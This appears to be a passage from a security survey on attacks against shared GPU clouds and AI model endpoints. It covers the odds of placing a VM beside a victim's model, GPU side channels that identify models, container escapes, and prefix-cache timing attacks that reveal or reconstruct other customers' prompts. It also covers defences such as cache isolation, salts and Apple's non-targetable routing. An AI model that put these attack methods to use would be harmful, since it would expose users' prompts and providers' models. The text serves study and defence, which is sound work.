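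An outsider can get code onto shared GPU servers by renting a VM with a GPU, using a serverless platform that offers GPUs, or uploading a model to a hosting service. Uploading a model can be enough because AI models are in practice code, as the cloud security company Wiz points out. People who can only send prompts run no code of their own on the servers and depend on how the service routes their requests.

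### What tenants of a GPU server share

GPU servers often hold eight GPUs, which a provider can rent to different tenants. Each GPU has its own processor cores, caches and memory, but the tenants share the host's main memory. On some servers they also share NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, or the switches that join these links. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes one such arrangement on B300 servers, in a mode meant for confidential computing. Before a tenant's VM starts, the host's software assigns it one, two, four or eight GPUs and part of the shared switches.

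A provider can also use NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) to split a large data-centre GPU into partitions that run at the same time, up to seven on an H100. Each partition has its own compute units, slices of the GPU's last-level cache, and memory channels (Gu, Levine and colleagues, *Behind Bars*, 2026).

With time-slicing, programs take turns on the whole GPU. NVIDIA's drivers do this by default, according to Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*. NVIDIA's vGPU software extends it to VMs, giving each VM a fixed part of the GPU's memory and turns of a few milliseconds. Azure, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Vultr sell such VMs, as Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026) report in *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*.

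| Arrangement | Separate for each tenant | Still shared |
|---|---|---|
| Whole GPUs on a shared host | GPU cores, caches and memory | Host memory and, on some servers, links or switches between GPUs |
| MIG partitions | Compute units, cache slices and memory channels | Some other parts of the GPU, and the host |
| Time-slicing with vGPU | A fixed part of GPU memory | Cores, caches and address tables, in turn, and the host |

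The size of the victim's model limits which sharing arrangement is possible. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB, so each replica needs at least two 80 GB H100s. A seventh of an H100's memory is about 11 GB, enough for roughly five billion parameters. A replica that fills all eight GPUs on a host leaves no room for another tenant, so the largest models are the least exposed to neighbours.

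### Narrowing down the pool

An attacker who knows the victim's region and GPU type only has to search servers in that region with that type of GPU. Knowing the type alone may not narrow the search much. For example, Azure offered its shared A10 GPUs in five regions in 2022 and in 48 by 2025, according to Jin and colleagues.

Providers rarely publish how many hosts they have of each type, so any calculation has to assume a number. Suppose a region has 200 suitable hosts, each with eight GPUs and two memory controllers, the circuits through which processors and GPUs reach main memory. The victim has one replica, on one GPU, and the provider places every attacker VM at random. The reference probability formula then gives these results:

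| What the attacker has to share | Number in the assumed pool | Chance with 20 attacker VMs | Attacker VMs needed for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's host | 200 | 9.5% | 139 |
| The victim's memory controller | 400 | 4.9% | 277 |
| The victim's GPU | 1,600 | 1.2% | 1,109 |

The last row applies only if the provider divides its GPUs among tenants. The chance of sharing a host is still much higher than the 0.04% for 20 VMs in a data centre with 50,000 hosts, and it rises quickly with the number of the victim's replicas. If the victim had ten replicas on ten hosts, 20 attacker VMs would reach at least one of those hosts about 64% of the time.

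The formula assumes that every host has room, which is especially doubtful for GPUs. If each attacker VM took a whole GPU, 139 of them would occupy almost 9% of the assumed pool. Scarcity can also make a search very short or block it entirely. If only ten of the 200 hosts had a free GPU and the victim's host were among them, a single launch would have a one in ten chance of reaching it. If the victim's host were full, the attacker would have no chance until another tenant released a GPU there.

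### The cost of landing beside a victim

With a small pool, the attacker needs fewer launches, but each one costs more. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, renting 139 GPUs for an hour would cost $417. The same number of small VMs would have cost about $3.60 at the lowest price Varadarajan and colleagues found in 2015. Providers also limit how many GPUs an account can rent. If the limit were eight, the attacker would need 18 accounts to run all 139 at once.

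Prices and limits would also prevent an attacker from directly copying Zhao and colleagues' attack on Google Cloud Run, which ran 4,800 cheap containers at a time. At one GPU per container, that would require three times as many GPUs as the assumed pool contains. An attacker could launch smaller batches, but the scheduler might keep returning the same hosts, as EC2's did in 2008.

GPU schedulers may follow patterns, as the placement policies of ordinary clouds do. On the B300 servers, for example, a tenant who wants four GPUs needs a free group of four that the switches can connect, which rules out many hosts with some free capacity. It is unclear whether an attacker could use this to be placed closer to a particular tenant.

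No published study appears to have located a chosen victim's model on a commercial GPU cloud by getting an instance placed on the same server. Research on GPU side channels usually assumes that attacker and victim already share the hardware. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez et al., 2025) defends this assumption by citing earlier placement attacks, including those on Cloud Run. Those attacks are good evidence that co-residency is possible in public clouds, but weak evidence about GPU VMs, which are scarcer and much more expensive than the containers involved.

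An attacker studying GPU placement would need a way to recognise hardware across launches. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a fingerprint that an ordinary tenant can take by timing programs on the rented GPU. The fingerprint is meant to help customers check that they received the GPU they paid for and that the provider has not moved their job to another. In one test, network measurements from 169 public probes also placed a rented B200 GPU's host within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named.

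Like the boot-time fingerprints on Cloud Run, this fingerprint could help an attacker count the different GPUs that a series of launches had reached, but not identify which GPU the victim was using.

### Earlier maps of rented FPGAs

Researchers had already mapped another kind of rented accelerator, the FPGA, a chip whose circuits the customer can reconfigure. *Pentimento* (2023), a study of data left in cloud FPGAs, cites *Fingerprinting Cloud FPGA Infrastructures* (2020) and *Cloud FPGA Cartography using PCIe Contention* (2021). The word "cartography" in the second title comes from Ristenpart and colleagues' term for mapping EC2.

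The survey *Multi-Tenant Cloud FPGA* (2022) explains how contention revealed the layout of Amazon's F1 servers. Each server had eight FPGAs in two groups of four. Every FPGA belonged to one tenant at a time, but those in a group shared part of the PCIe bus, which connects accelerators to the rest of the server. When one FPGA saturated the bus, transfers to others in its group slowed down, so a tenant with two FPGAs could test whether they were in the same group.

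In one 24-hour trial, researchers rented three large F1 VMs with 24 FPGAs in total. Each VM had as many FPGAs as a whole server, so the researchers could learn which FPGAs were located together, but not how easily one customer could get a VM on the same server as another customer's.

*Gotcha! I Know What You are Doing on the FPGA Cloud* (2023) used contention on PCIe to recognise what a neighbouring FPGA was computing. The researchers tested accelerators for tasks such as signal processing and numerical simulation. They presented this as a way to find a suitable victim before starting a more demanding attack, and an attacker might use the newer GPU channels in the same way.

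### Signals between whole GPUs

Zhang and colleagues found that some of NVIDIA's counters for traffic on NVLink, which connects GPUs, include other users' traffic. In their test across VMs, the victim rendered one of 50 animated characters while the attacker read the counters on a different GPU. A classifier identified the character with an F1 score of about 89%, a measure that penalises both missed and false identifications. A random guess would be right 2% of the time.

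The researchers rented one Google Cloud VM with four GPUs and created both the attacker's and the victim's VMs inside it, though they describe the result as a leak between VMs on Google Cloud. The experiment shows that traffic patterns can leak between VMs whose GPUs are linked, but not that Google would ever give linked GPUs to two different customers.

The attack also relied on an older driver that leaves the counters readable, though a tenant can often install one in their own VM. The researchers tested older hardware, the first two generations of NVLink on P100 and V100 GPUs, and left the switches in newer servers for later work.

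A more recent channel works without a link between the GPUs. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) had one GPU repeatedly read its own data from the host's main memory and time the reads. The reads took longer when another GPU wrote to main memory through the same controller. On a server with two processors, this added 336 nanoseconds to the usual 845. A victim using the other processor's controller added only 0.3 nanoseconds.

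The delay depended on how many different pages of memory the victim wrote to, and hardly at all on the amount of data if the victim kept reusing a few pages. Before a GPU can reach main memory, the host has to translate the addresses it uses, and the translation tables are also in main memory. Writing to more pages requires more lookups in these tables. The signal disappeared when the researchers switched translation off on their workstation and returned when they switched it back on. This supports their explanation, although switching translation off may also have changed other parts of the path to memory.

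Song and colleagues used the channel to monitor language models that kept part of their data in main memory. The attacker sent no requests to the model and measured only how long each disturbance lasted. When the attack could separate consecutive requests, it ranked the answers by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. With three larger models, it did this in six of nine test runs. Requests a second or less apart merged into one, so the method would work poorly on a replica that handles many users at once.

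The attack failed in tests on a more realistic setup, which ran vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, with an add-on that moves stored results to main memory. In four configurations, the attacker could detect activity no better than by guessing, probably because the data moved in short bursts.

The channel may be more useful for studying placement. Two cooperating programs on different GPUs used it to send 512 random bits at 20 bits a second without an error. Researchers with two rented GPUs could use such a signal as ground truth for whether the GPUs share a memory controller, much as earlier studies used signals sent through hard disks and the memory bus. Song and colleagues showed that the channel works between processes, containers and user accounts, but did not test it between VMs.

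### Signals within a divided GPU

MIG partitions have separate parts of the GPU's cache, which prevents the usual cache attacks. Gu and colleagues found that an attacker could still work out when a neighbour was launching kernels, the many small tasks that make up a GPU program. Launching a kernel triggers a memory barrier, which keeps memory operations in the right order, and barriers in one partition slightly delayed a certain kind of read in the others.

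Different language models launch kernels in different patterns, so the researchers could identify the model a neighbour was running. They could also distinguish the time the model spent processing a prompt from the time it spent generating an answer, and estimate the length of each.

In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) reported two more leaks on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one module. The GH200 counts how often the GPU uses each region of main memory and moves frequently used data closer to the GPU. All MIG partitions share one pool of counters, and one partition can exhaust it by using about 360 to 380 regions. The partitions also share the driver that moves the data, so activity in one partition can delay moves in another.

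From these delays, Nazaraliyev and colleagues could distinguish language models with around 90% accuracy or better and estimate how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. NVIDIA told them that it did not consider this a security issue, because the leak was coarse and untrusted tenants did not share NVLink. The researchers replied that their attack does not need a shared NVLink. The leak is coarse, since it reveals neither the text of a prompt nor the model's weights, but an attacker checking for co-residency needs only enough detail to recognise the victim.

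On time-sliced GPUs, the attacker can look for traces the victim leaves between turns. Jin and colleagues looked for them in the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small table of recently translated memory addresses, by filling and timing it much as in a cache attack. On virtual desktops, this identified with 91% accuracy which of 100 websites the victim was visiting. The researchers did not try it on AI models.

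Kim and colleagues instead measured the length of a neighbour's turns on the GPU. From this they could identify which of 20 image-recognition models the neighbour was training, with an average F1 score of about 94%. When other programs were also using the GPU, the average fell to about 74%, and the lowest score was 50%.

Jin and colleagues argue that this kind of noise should be low in real clouds, because providers put fewer tenants on an expensive GPU than on a CPU. They rented VMs on Azure and Alibaba Cloud and saw little TLB activity from other tenants. However, they measured only a few VMs, and a quiet GPU may have had no other active tenant at the time.

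### What the tests have in common

The studies differ in how far they separated the attacker from the victim:

| Study | Main hardware | How attacker and victim were separated |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A local P100 server and a V100 VM on Google Cloud | Two VMs inside one rented VM, in the test across VMs |
| Song and colleagues | A workstation, a two-processor server and a rented server | Processes, containers or user accounts |
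| Gu and colleagues | Mainly one H100 server | MIG partitions |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | GH200 servers on a research testbed and Lambda Cloud | MIG partitions, with a shared driver |
| Jin and colleagues | The researchers' own A10 server, set up like an Azure one | VMs that each had a third of the GPU |
| Kim and colleagues | Three generations of NVIDIA GPU | Programs taking turns on one GPU |

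In none of these attacks did a cloud provider place the attacker and the victim together as separate customers. Jin and colleagues came closest to a commercial setup by matching Azure's GPU, memory share and scheduling.

Recognising an openly available model would not reveal who is running it, just as recognising a common web server or database would not. If the model is private, the attacker may have no copy to learn its pattern from. An attacker who can query the victim's service could instead send a burst of requests and check whether it coincides with activity on a neighbouring GPU, as Ristenpart and colleagues did with web servers in 2009. But a large service might send those requests to a replica on another host.

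Even a fairly accurate check could produce several false matches. In the assumed pool of 200 hosts, 139 randomly placed attacker VMs would land on about 100 different hosts. If the check wrongly flagged the neighbours on 5% of those hosts, the attacker would have about five false matches and an even chance of a real one. None of these studies measured how often its method would pick the wrong tenant in a search like this.

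### Breaking out of the container

Attackers who can escape from their own container may not need to find the victim's host. At Black Hat 2024, two Wiz researchers described a year of work on the hosting services Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. They were able to reach confidential data and models on these platforms, according to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024).

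Wiz found weaknesses in two systems that many Hugging Face customers shared. A malicious model could have gained extra privileges on the inference system and reached other customers' models. An attacker who took over the system that builds customers' applications could in theory have tampered with software that other customers relied on. Because the systems were shared, neither attack would have required launching replicas until one landed beside a chosen victim. Wiz and Hugging Face worked together to address the problems.

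*Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson and Riancho, 2025) also describes a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. The flaw let a malicious container escape onto its host, and NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.16.2. The researchers also worked with Replicate and DigitalOcean to fix the problems they had found there.

In July 2025, Wiz disclosed another flaw in the same toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, which had a severity score of 9.0 out of 10 and gave a malicious container full control of its host. NVIDIA warned that an attacker could read or alter data and disrupt services (The Hacker News, 2025). According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025), the flaw affected about 37% of cloud services, and NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8.

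An attacker who controls a host could expose the weights and prompts of every model running there, whereas the GPU side channels revealed only which model a neighbour was running or how long its answers were. The attacker may also be able to move to other systems in the cluster, depending on which ones the host can reach.

Ben Sasson and Riancho advise providers to add VMs or a sandbox such as gVisor rather than rely on containers alone. Providers can also restrict each host's access to the rest of the cluster. An attacker who still escaped would then get only the models on that host, and would again have to find the host running the victim's model.

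## Request routing at shared model endpoints

Most customers of a commercial AI model only send prompts to an endpoint, a network address that accepts requests for the model. A program called the router assigns each prompt to a replica, much as a placement policy assigns VMs to hosts. An attacker who can only send prompts cannot choose an instance type or launch time, but can choose the prompt's text, which on many services influences which replica receives it.

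### What a replica keeps from earlier prompts

A language model answers a prompt in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the answer. In the second, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time. For each token, the model calculates keys and values, which are intermediate results it needs for all later tokens. The replica stores them in the key-value (KV) cache. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the cache's size as roughly 1 MB per token.

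A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same words, the results for the shared opening are identical, so a replica can calculate them once and reuse them. This is called prefix caching. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) describes how serving programs find a match. They divide each prompt into blocks, which are 16 tokens long in vLLM, and calculate a label for each block:

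label of block j = H(label of block j − 1, tokens in block j)

H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short code. Each label depends on its block and everything before it, so a new prompt matches an old one up to the first block that differs. Unless the provider adds customer information to the labels, one customer's prompt can match another's.

A match lets the replica skip prefill for the shared opening, so the answer starts sooner. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, measured the time saved on an L40S GPU at 68 milliseconds for 1,024 reused tokens and about 300 milliseconds for 4,096.

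Replicas also process requests in batches. With vLLM's default settings on that GPU, each step handles up to 2,048 tokens from several users' requests, and any remaining tokens wait for the next step. Other users' requests can therefore affect when a user's answer starts.

When replicas have separate caches, as they often do, a prompt benefits only if it reaches the replica that holds the matching entry. Cloudflare's *Prompt caching* describes a setting that keeps a customer's related requests on one replica, and Fireworks AI has a similar session key. OpenAI chooses a machine based on a hash of the prompt's first tokens and how busy the machines are. A router available for vLLM sends each prompt to the replica with the longest matching opening.

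### How a correct guess finds the right replica

Suppose a provider lets all its customers share cached prefixes and routes prompts by their opening. An attacker could then test a guess about someone else's prompt:

1. The victim sends a prompt. The router picks a replica, which keeps the results in its cache.
2. The attacker sends a prompt that starts with the guessed text.
3. If the guess is right, the router sees the same opening and picks the same replica.
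4. The replica finds the match and skips most of the prefill, so the first token arrives unusually fast.
5. If the guess is wrong, the prompt matches nothing wherever it goes, and the first token takes the normal time.

An attacker and victim at a shared model endpoint reach the same replica because they send the same text, whereas placement locality on EC2 in 2008 put them on the same host because they started VMs at about the same time. The attacker also needs no separate co-residency check, since a fast first token shows both that the prompt reached the right replica and that the guessed text was correct.

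However, the attacker has to guess the text, and a match shows only that someone sent it recently. If thousands of people use an application that puts the same instructions before every prompt, an attacker who finds those instructions in the cache learns nothing about any particular user. The method is more useful against text that few people would send, such as a confidential document the attacker already has, or a standard form with a few personal details to fill in.

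### Random routing compared with prefix-based routing

Suppose a service has R replicas with separate caches, and its router picks one at random for every prompt. If the victim has sent a text v times and no entry has expired, the chance that one correct guess reaches a replica holding it is

1 − (1 − 1/R)^v

This is the reference probability again, with replicas in place of hosts. Under ideal prefix-based routing, the guess always reaches the right replica:

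| Replicas (R) | Random routing, victim sent the text once | Random routing, victim sent it 25 times | Prefix-based routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 20 | 5% | 72% | 100% |
| 100 | 1% | 22% | 100% |

Real routers fall short of the values in the last column because they also balance load. OpenAI warns that traffic above 15 requests a minute can overflow to other machines.

Under random routing, an attacker cannot simply repeat the guess until it reaches the right replica, because each attempt caches the guessed text on the replica that handles it. With 20 replicas, there is a 56% chance that at least two of the first six attempts reach the same one. The later attempt would then be fast even if the victim had never sent the text.

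Sun and Xiao tested both kinds of routing on their own servers. They scored each attack by its advantage, which is how often it reports a text as cached when it is, minus how often it does so when it is not. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. These are the results for a 1,024-token text with the servers at a quarter of their capacity:

| Routing | Two replicas | Four replicas |
|---|---|---|
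| Prefix-based | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| In turn, ignoring the cache, one guess | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| In turn, ignoring the cache, one guess for each replica | 0.74 | 0.41 |

With four replicas, sending requests to each replica in turn put the single guess on the victim's replica in only 13% of trials, so the 0.02 partly reflects bad luck. The pattern still agrees with the calculation. The protection also hurts honest customers who repeat their own prompts, because their requests can miss the replica that holds the earlier results. With 20 replicas and random routing, a customer's second request would find the results of the first only 5% of the time.

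### Which commercial services shared their caches

The attack also requires a cache that different customers share. In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers for such a cache. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from a "victim" account, then a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending from an "attacker" account. They compared 250 response times for the attacker's prompts with 250 for entirely new prompts, and counted a difference only if it would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

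Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared the cache among all customers for at least one model. Deep Infra, Fireworks AI, Lepton AI, Perplexity and Replicate did so for a Llama chat model. OpenAI and Microsoft Azure did so for an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. For its chat model, OpenAI shared cached prompts only within a customer's organisation, as did Anthropic, and both companies had documented this.

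The audit detected cache sharing at Fireworks AI, Perplexity and Replicate after a single victim request. With 250 timings of each kind, a result that strong requires roughly 28% or more of the attacker's prompts to hit the cache. Random routing could produce that hit rate after one victim request only if there were no more than three or four replicas. These three services therefore probably had very few replicas of the model, routed prompts by prefix, or let replicas share a cache. At the two embedding services, the audit needed 25 victim requests to detect sharing. Gu and colleagues thought these services might route requests randomly among servers with separate caches.

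The strict statistical test shows that sharing existed, but an attacker would have to judge from far fewer timings. When the researchers classified individual response times, their average precision was mostly around 0.8, where guessing would score about 0.5. It stayed fairly high for prompts of 1,000 tokens or more and fell towards 0.5 as prompts became shorter.

The researchers also tried to recover an unknown prompt one token at a time and failed. They could not reliably detect one extra matching token, and a single mistake ruins every later guess. They also could not easily repeat a measurement, because their own attempts filled the cache.

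The researchers reported the results to the providers in October 2024 and waited more than 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the paper appeared.

### Recovering whole prompts on a test server

Wu and colleagues recovered simulated users' prompts token by token on a server they controlled, which ran a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on one A100 GPU with the serving program SGLang. SGLang's scheduler moved waiting prompts with the longest cached match to the front of the queue. The attacker could therefore send several candidates for the next token and see which answer came back out of turn, which is easier to detect than a difference of a few milliseconds.

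When the attacker knew the template of the victim's prompt, the attack recovered all or part of the victim's input an average of 99% of the time. It recovered unknown templates 98% of the time, and succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker had no background knowledge. In one example, the attacker used 60 requests to learn a person's gender, age, weight and height.

The test server had only one replica, so every guess reached the victim's cache. On a service with 20 replicas and random routing, a correct guess at a prompt the victim had sent once would go to a replica that hadn't cached it 95% of the time. A commercial service may also use another scheduler or keep customers' caches separate. The experiment shows what a shared cache can leak in conditions that favour the attacker, while the audit shows that some commercial services shared a cache between customers. Neither study recovered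 a stranger's prompt from a commercial service.

Wu and colleagues informed the developers of SGLang as well as OpenAI, ByteDance and Anthropic. At publication, ByteDance had acknowledged the side channel and the researchers were discussing changes with SGLang's developers. In May 2025, MITRE published *vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025), a vulnerability record for vLLM's version of the problem. The vulnerability's severity score is only 2.6 out of 10, partly because the attack is complex.

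### Reading a match from the requests behind it

Delaying fast answers until they look like slow ones is not enough to hide the effect of a shared cache, as Sun and Xiao showed in November 2026. When a replica skips the cached part of a prompt, it starts on the next requests in the queue sooner. An attacker can therefore send short requests right after a guessed prompt and time those instead of the answer to the guess.

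The tests ran vLLM on an L40S GPU and replayed a public record of real conversation traffic to simulate other users. At up to half the server's capacity, a single guess was enough to detect cached texts of 256 to 4,096 tokens with an advantage of at least 0.98. The guess's own response time was nearly useless for detecting a 1,024-token text at a quarter and half of capacity, with an advantage between −0.03 and 0.19. Earlier attacks that relied on that time may therefore understate how much a busy shared cache leaks.

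In one test, the victim queried a system that looked up passages from 48 Wikipedia articles and added them to the prompt. The attacker, who knew when the victim would ask, tried to identify which of four passages the system had retrieved first. The attacker was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% of the time at half capacity, compared with 25% for guessing.

The attack is less suited to broad searches. It wrongly reported a match in only one of 782 trials. But if just one guess in 1,000 is correct, the error rates that Sun and Xiao could establish guarantee only that at least 14% of reported matches are real. The attack is harder on servers that process more tokens in each step, and the attacker's requests must arrive in a short burst with few other requests among them. Sun and Xiao did not measure any commercial service.

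Random delays would have to be long to hide the effect. On an idle server, Sun and Xiao had to delay every response by an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, depending on the length of the match, to reduce the advantage to 0.1. These delays were 9 to 16 times the time saved by the cache, so customers would have been better off without it.

Other proposals share the cache until they detect suspicious activity. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) isolates a cached opening after another user reuses it, but Sun and Xiao could still detect the first reuse with an advantage of about 0.98. *Mirage* (2026) obscures response times once it detects a pattern of probing. Sun and Xiao did not test it, but an attacker who needs only one guess may have the answer before any pattern appears.

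Researchers have proved that if customers within ordinary rate limits can learn nothing about each other's prompts, they also gain nothing from each other's cached text. Only the provider can still benefit, for instance by saving energy. A provider that passes on the savings from a shared cache to customers therefore accepts some leakage.

### Keeping customers' caches apart

Large providers now state in their documentation that different organisations do not share cached prompts:

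| Service | Who can share cached prompts | Finer separation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One organisation, within one processing region | A separate key for each customer or user |
| Anthropic's own API, Claude Platform on AWS, Microsoft Foundry | One workspace within an organisation | More workspaces |
| Anthropic's models on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | One organisation | More organisations |
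| Fireworks AI, shared service | One account | An isolation key |
| Fireworks AI, dedicated deployment | Everyone whose requests go to that deployment | An isolation key |

Fireworks AI's *Prompt caching* gives timing attacks as a reason for separating caches. In 2024, the company was one of the providers that shared a cache among all customers. OpenAI also recommends separate keys to prevent one user of an application from probing for another's prompts.

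Some current caching rules also make it harder to recover a prompt token by token within a shared cache. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the service saves a prompt only up to marked points, and a later prompt must match everything before one of them. OpenAI's newer models work similarly, with a minimum of 1,024 tokens. An attacker would have to guess a whole section at once instead of confirming it token by token. But both companies report how many cached tokens each request used, so anyone who can see that figure doesn't need to time responses.

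Separating caches by account fails when many people share one account. Relay services resell access to AI models and may send all their clients' prompts through a single account. The provider then treats the clients as one customer and lets them share a cache. Sun and Xiao report that they and other researchers have found relays that merge clients in this way.

A relay or application can fix this with a salt, a secret value for each user that goes into the label of the first block. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells private AI inference, compares it to an invisible first word on every prompt. Two users' prompts then differ from the start and can never match. vLLM's *Prefix caching* describes built-in support for salts. Where a service has no such option, NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* suggests that developers put a unique session identifier near the start of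 the prompt, which has much the same effect.

Researchers disagree about how much of caching's benefit is lost when each user has a separate cache. Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep many of the benefits, because different people seldom send prompts with long identical openings. *CachePrune* (2026) reports that ending sharing between users removes most of the gain. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) proposes sharing only text that seems harmless. It reports up to 2.66 times the throughput of separate caches, though this is a best-case figure for the method it promotes.

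Separating caches adds computation, and the amount depends mainly on how much text users have in common. If 1,000 users of an application all send the same 2,000-token instructions, a replica with one shared cache processes those tokens once, while a replica with 1,000 separate caches processes two million tokens. Letting the application's users share a cache and excluding only outsiders avoids most of this extra computation, which may be why large providers separate organisations by default and leave finer divisions to the customer. A salt for each user should add much less computation in private conversations, where most of the repeated text is the user's own history.

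Dedicated capacity keeps other customers' requests off the replicas, just as a dedicated host keeps other tenants' VMs off a server, but the customer pays for GPUs even when they are idle. It also does not separate the customer's own users from each other. Those users share one cache on Fireworks AI's dedicated deployments unless the customer sets isolation keys.

### Preventing anyone from steering a user's requests

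A stronger attacker might already control one of the servers and want a particular person's requests to go there. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service of the same name (PCC), announced in 2024, that runs AI models for requests too demanding for a user's device. One of its design requirements, non-targetability, is that an attacker who has compromised part of the system cannot direct a chosen user's requests to the compromised servers, which Apple calls nodes. Reaching that user would take a broad attack that Apple would probably notice.

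Apple does this mainly by keeping the sender's identity from the router. A relay run by an independent company removes the device's IP address. Each request carries a single-use credential that shows the sender is authorized to use the service but doesn't identify them. The router can read only this credential and the few details it needs to find the right model.

The router then offers the device a small set of nodes that are likely to be free. The device checks their certificates and encrypts the request so only those nodes can read it. Outsiders can also check the router's choices statistically, in case an attacker has taken over both the router and a node.

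For example, with 1,000 nodes and a random set of ten for each request, one compromised node could decrypt about 1% of requests. If a user sent 100 requests, there would be a 63% chance that the node could decrypt at least one. As with random placement of VMs, the design prevents a targeted attack, but some users' requests can still reach the compromised machine. The attacker would not know who sent a request unless its text identified the sender.

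Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) also rules out the routing that makes guessed prompts useful to attackers. Apple says that neither the user nor the content of a request can determine which node receives it, and that nodes delete the user's data after answering. An attacker therefore has no stored conversation to test guesses against, but PCC presumably has to reprocess a long conversation with each new message.

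In its review *PCC* (2024), the security company Trail of Bits wrote that nobody had applied non-targetability to machine learning before. Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (2026) that Private Cloud Compute would also run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres, where non-targetability would still be required. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections there during a summer preview. It also keeps a permanent public-style record of software releases and a tamper-evident ledger of the Google hardware, so that a compromised machine cannot join the pool undetected.
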